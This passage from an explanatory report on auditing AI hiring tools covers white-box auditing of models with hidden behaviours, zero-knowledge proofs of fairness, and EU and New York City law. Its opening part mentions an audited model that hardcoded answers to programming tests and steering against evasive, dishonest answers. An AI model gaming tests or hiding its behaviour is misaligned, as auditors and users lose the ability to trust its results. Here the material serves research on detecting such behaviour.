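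Sometimes a tool turned up the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. For a model that hardcoded the answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better, since Haiku 4.5 is small by the standards of late 2026.

A later study shows how much the design of a white-box tool matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built a new honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which a model either admits a past failure or evades the question. Two of their methods steer only the activations that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. On the *AuditBench* models trained on documents, these methods raised the discovery rate from 0.42–0.44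 without steering to 0.83–0.91.

They tested only those models, which are the easier ones to audit. Text completion had already succeeded in 83% to 87% of attempts on the same models, so the new vector has little or no advantage over the best black-box tool. One of the two methods also reduced the model's MMLU score from 82.2 to 65.8. That drop would be unacceptable in a product but matters less in an audit, where the steered model is used only to uncover what was hidden.

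These results weaken the case for white-box access less than the table might suggest. None of the 14 behaviours was a hiring bias, and the hiring auditor already knows which bias to look for. Text completion and user sampling also require control over the exact text that reaches the model, which a yes-or-no interface doesn't allow. The auditor could reasonably ask this vendor for raw access to the model, its activations, permission to fine-tune a copy on the vendor's servers, and the training records.

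Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he and the law professor Lilian Edwards warn that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise it.

### Proofs about a secret model

A vendor that won't reveal its model can still prove some facts about it. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the vendor can't later claim that it came from different ones. The vendor can then issue a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that a particular calculation used the committed weights without seeing them.

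*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used this to certify a fairness score for one person at a time. The score measures how far the person's other features could change before the model's decision might change, whatever value the sensitive feature takes. On German Credit data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and was 43.5 KB. The networks had at most ten hidden neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may not be feasible for very large models. A model that relied on occupation instead of gender could still get a good score.

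Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, proved that a LIME explanation came from the committed model. The company and the customer each supply a random number, and both numbers determine the altered copies of the input that LIME uses, so the company can't rerun LIME until it gets a convenient answer. For networks with two layers of 16 neurons, standard LIME proofs took up to 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and were at most 13 KB. The researchers warn that a company could still train the model to give innocent explanations for biased decisions. The proof would then certify that the misleading explanation was correctly computed.

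*FairZK* (2025) handles larger models by calculating fairness bounds from the weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset. It proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Mistral Small, one of the language models in the hiring study, has about 500 times as many parameters. For a vendor that uses a model of that size, the commitment is more practical than the proof. If the vendor publishes the commitment at the audit, an auditor who later inspects the servers can check whether the weights have changed.

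### What the law requires

The main European Union and New York City rules for such software require at most parts of this procedure. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under the rules it adopted in 2023, an independent auditor compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. This tests the tool's behaviour, so changing the explanation of its decisions would not change the result. But the city sets no maximum gap between groups' selection rates and doesn't require paired CVs, access to the model's internals or retraining.

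The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model the vendor may have built its software on. *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate these models and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can therefore test a model's behaviour, but it doesn't have to. Its evaluations check whether the developer has complied with the Act or investigate risks on a European scale, and they don't give the hiring auditor any right of access.

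The Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to this case, because they cover employment. Article 9 requires providers to test such systems before putting them on the market, but the vendor would run these tests itself. The new start date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The start was delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned quality management.

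The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) may make some bias tests easier. Measuring a racial gap among real applicants requires data on their race, which European law protects. The amendment lets more companies, including employers that use high-risk systems, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text, also entitles rejected applicants to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer must provide these, but the article does not require any test of whether the system behaves as the explanation suggests.

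The start date of this right is open to argument. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the delay to December 2027 concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. An employer could therefore argue that it owes no explanations under the Act until 2 December 2027.

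In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines that would link explanations to enforcement and redress. Without that link, an employer might give a rejected applicant the same document that the vendor sent the auditor.
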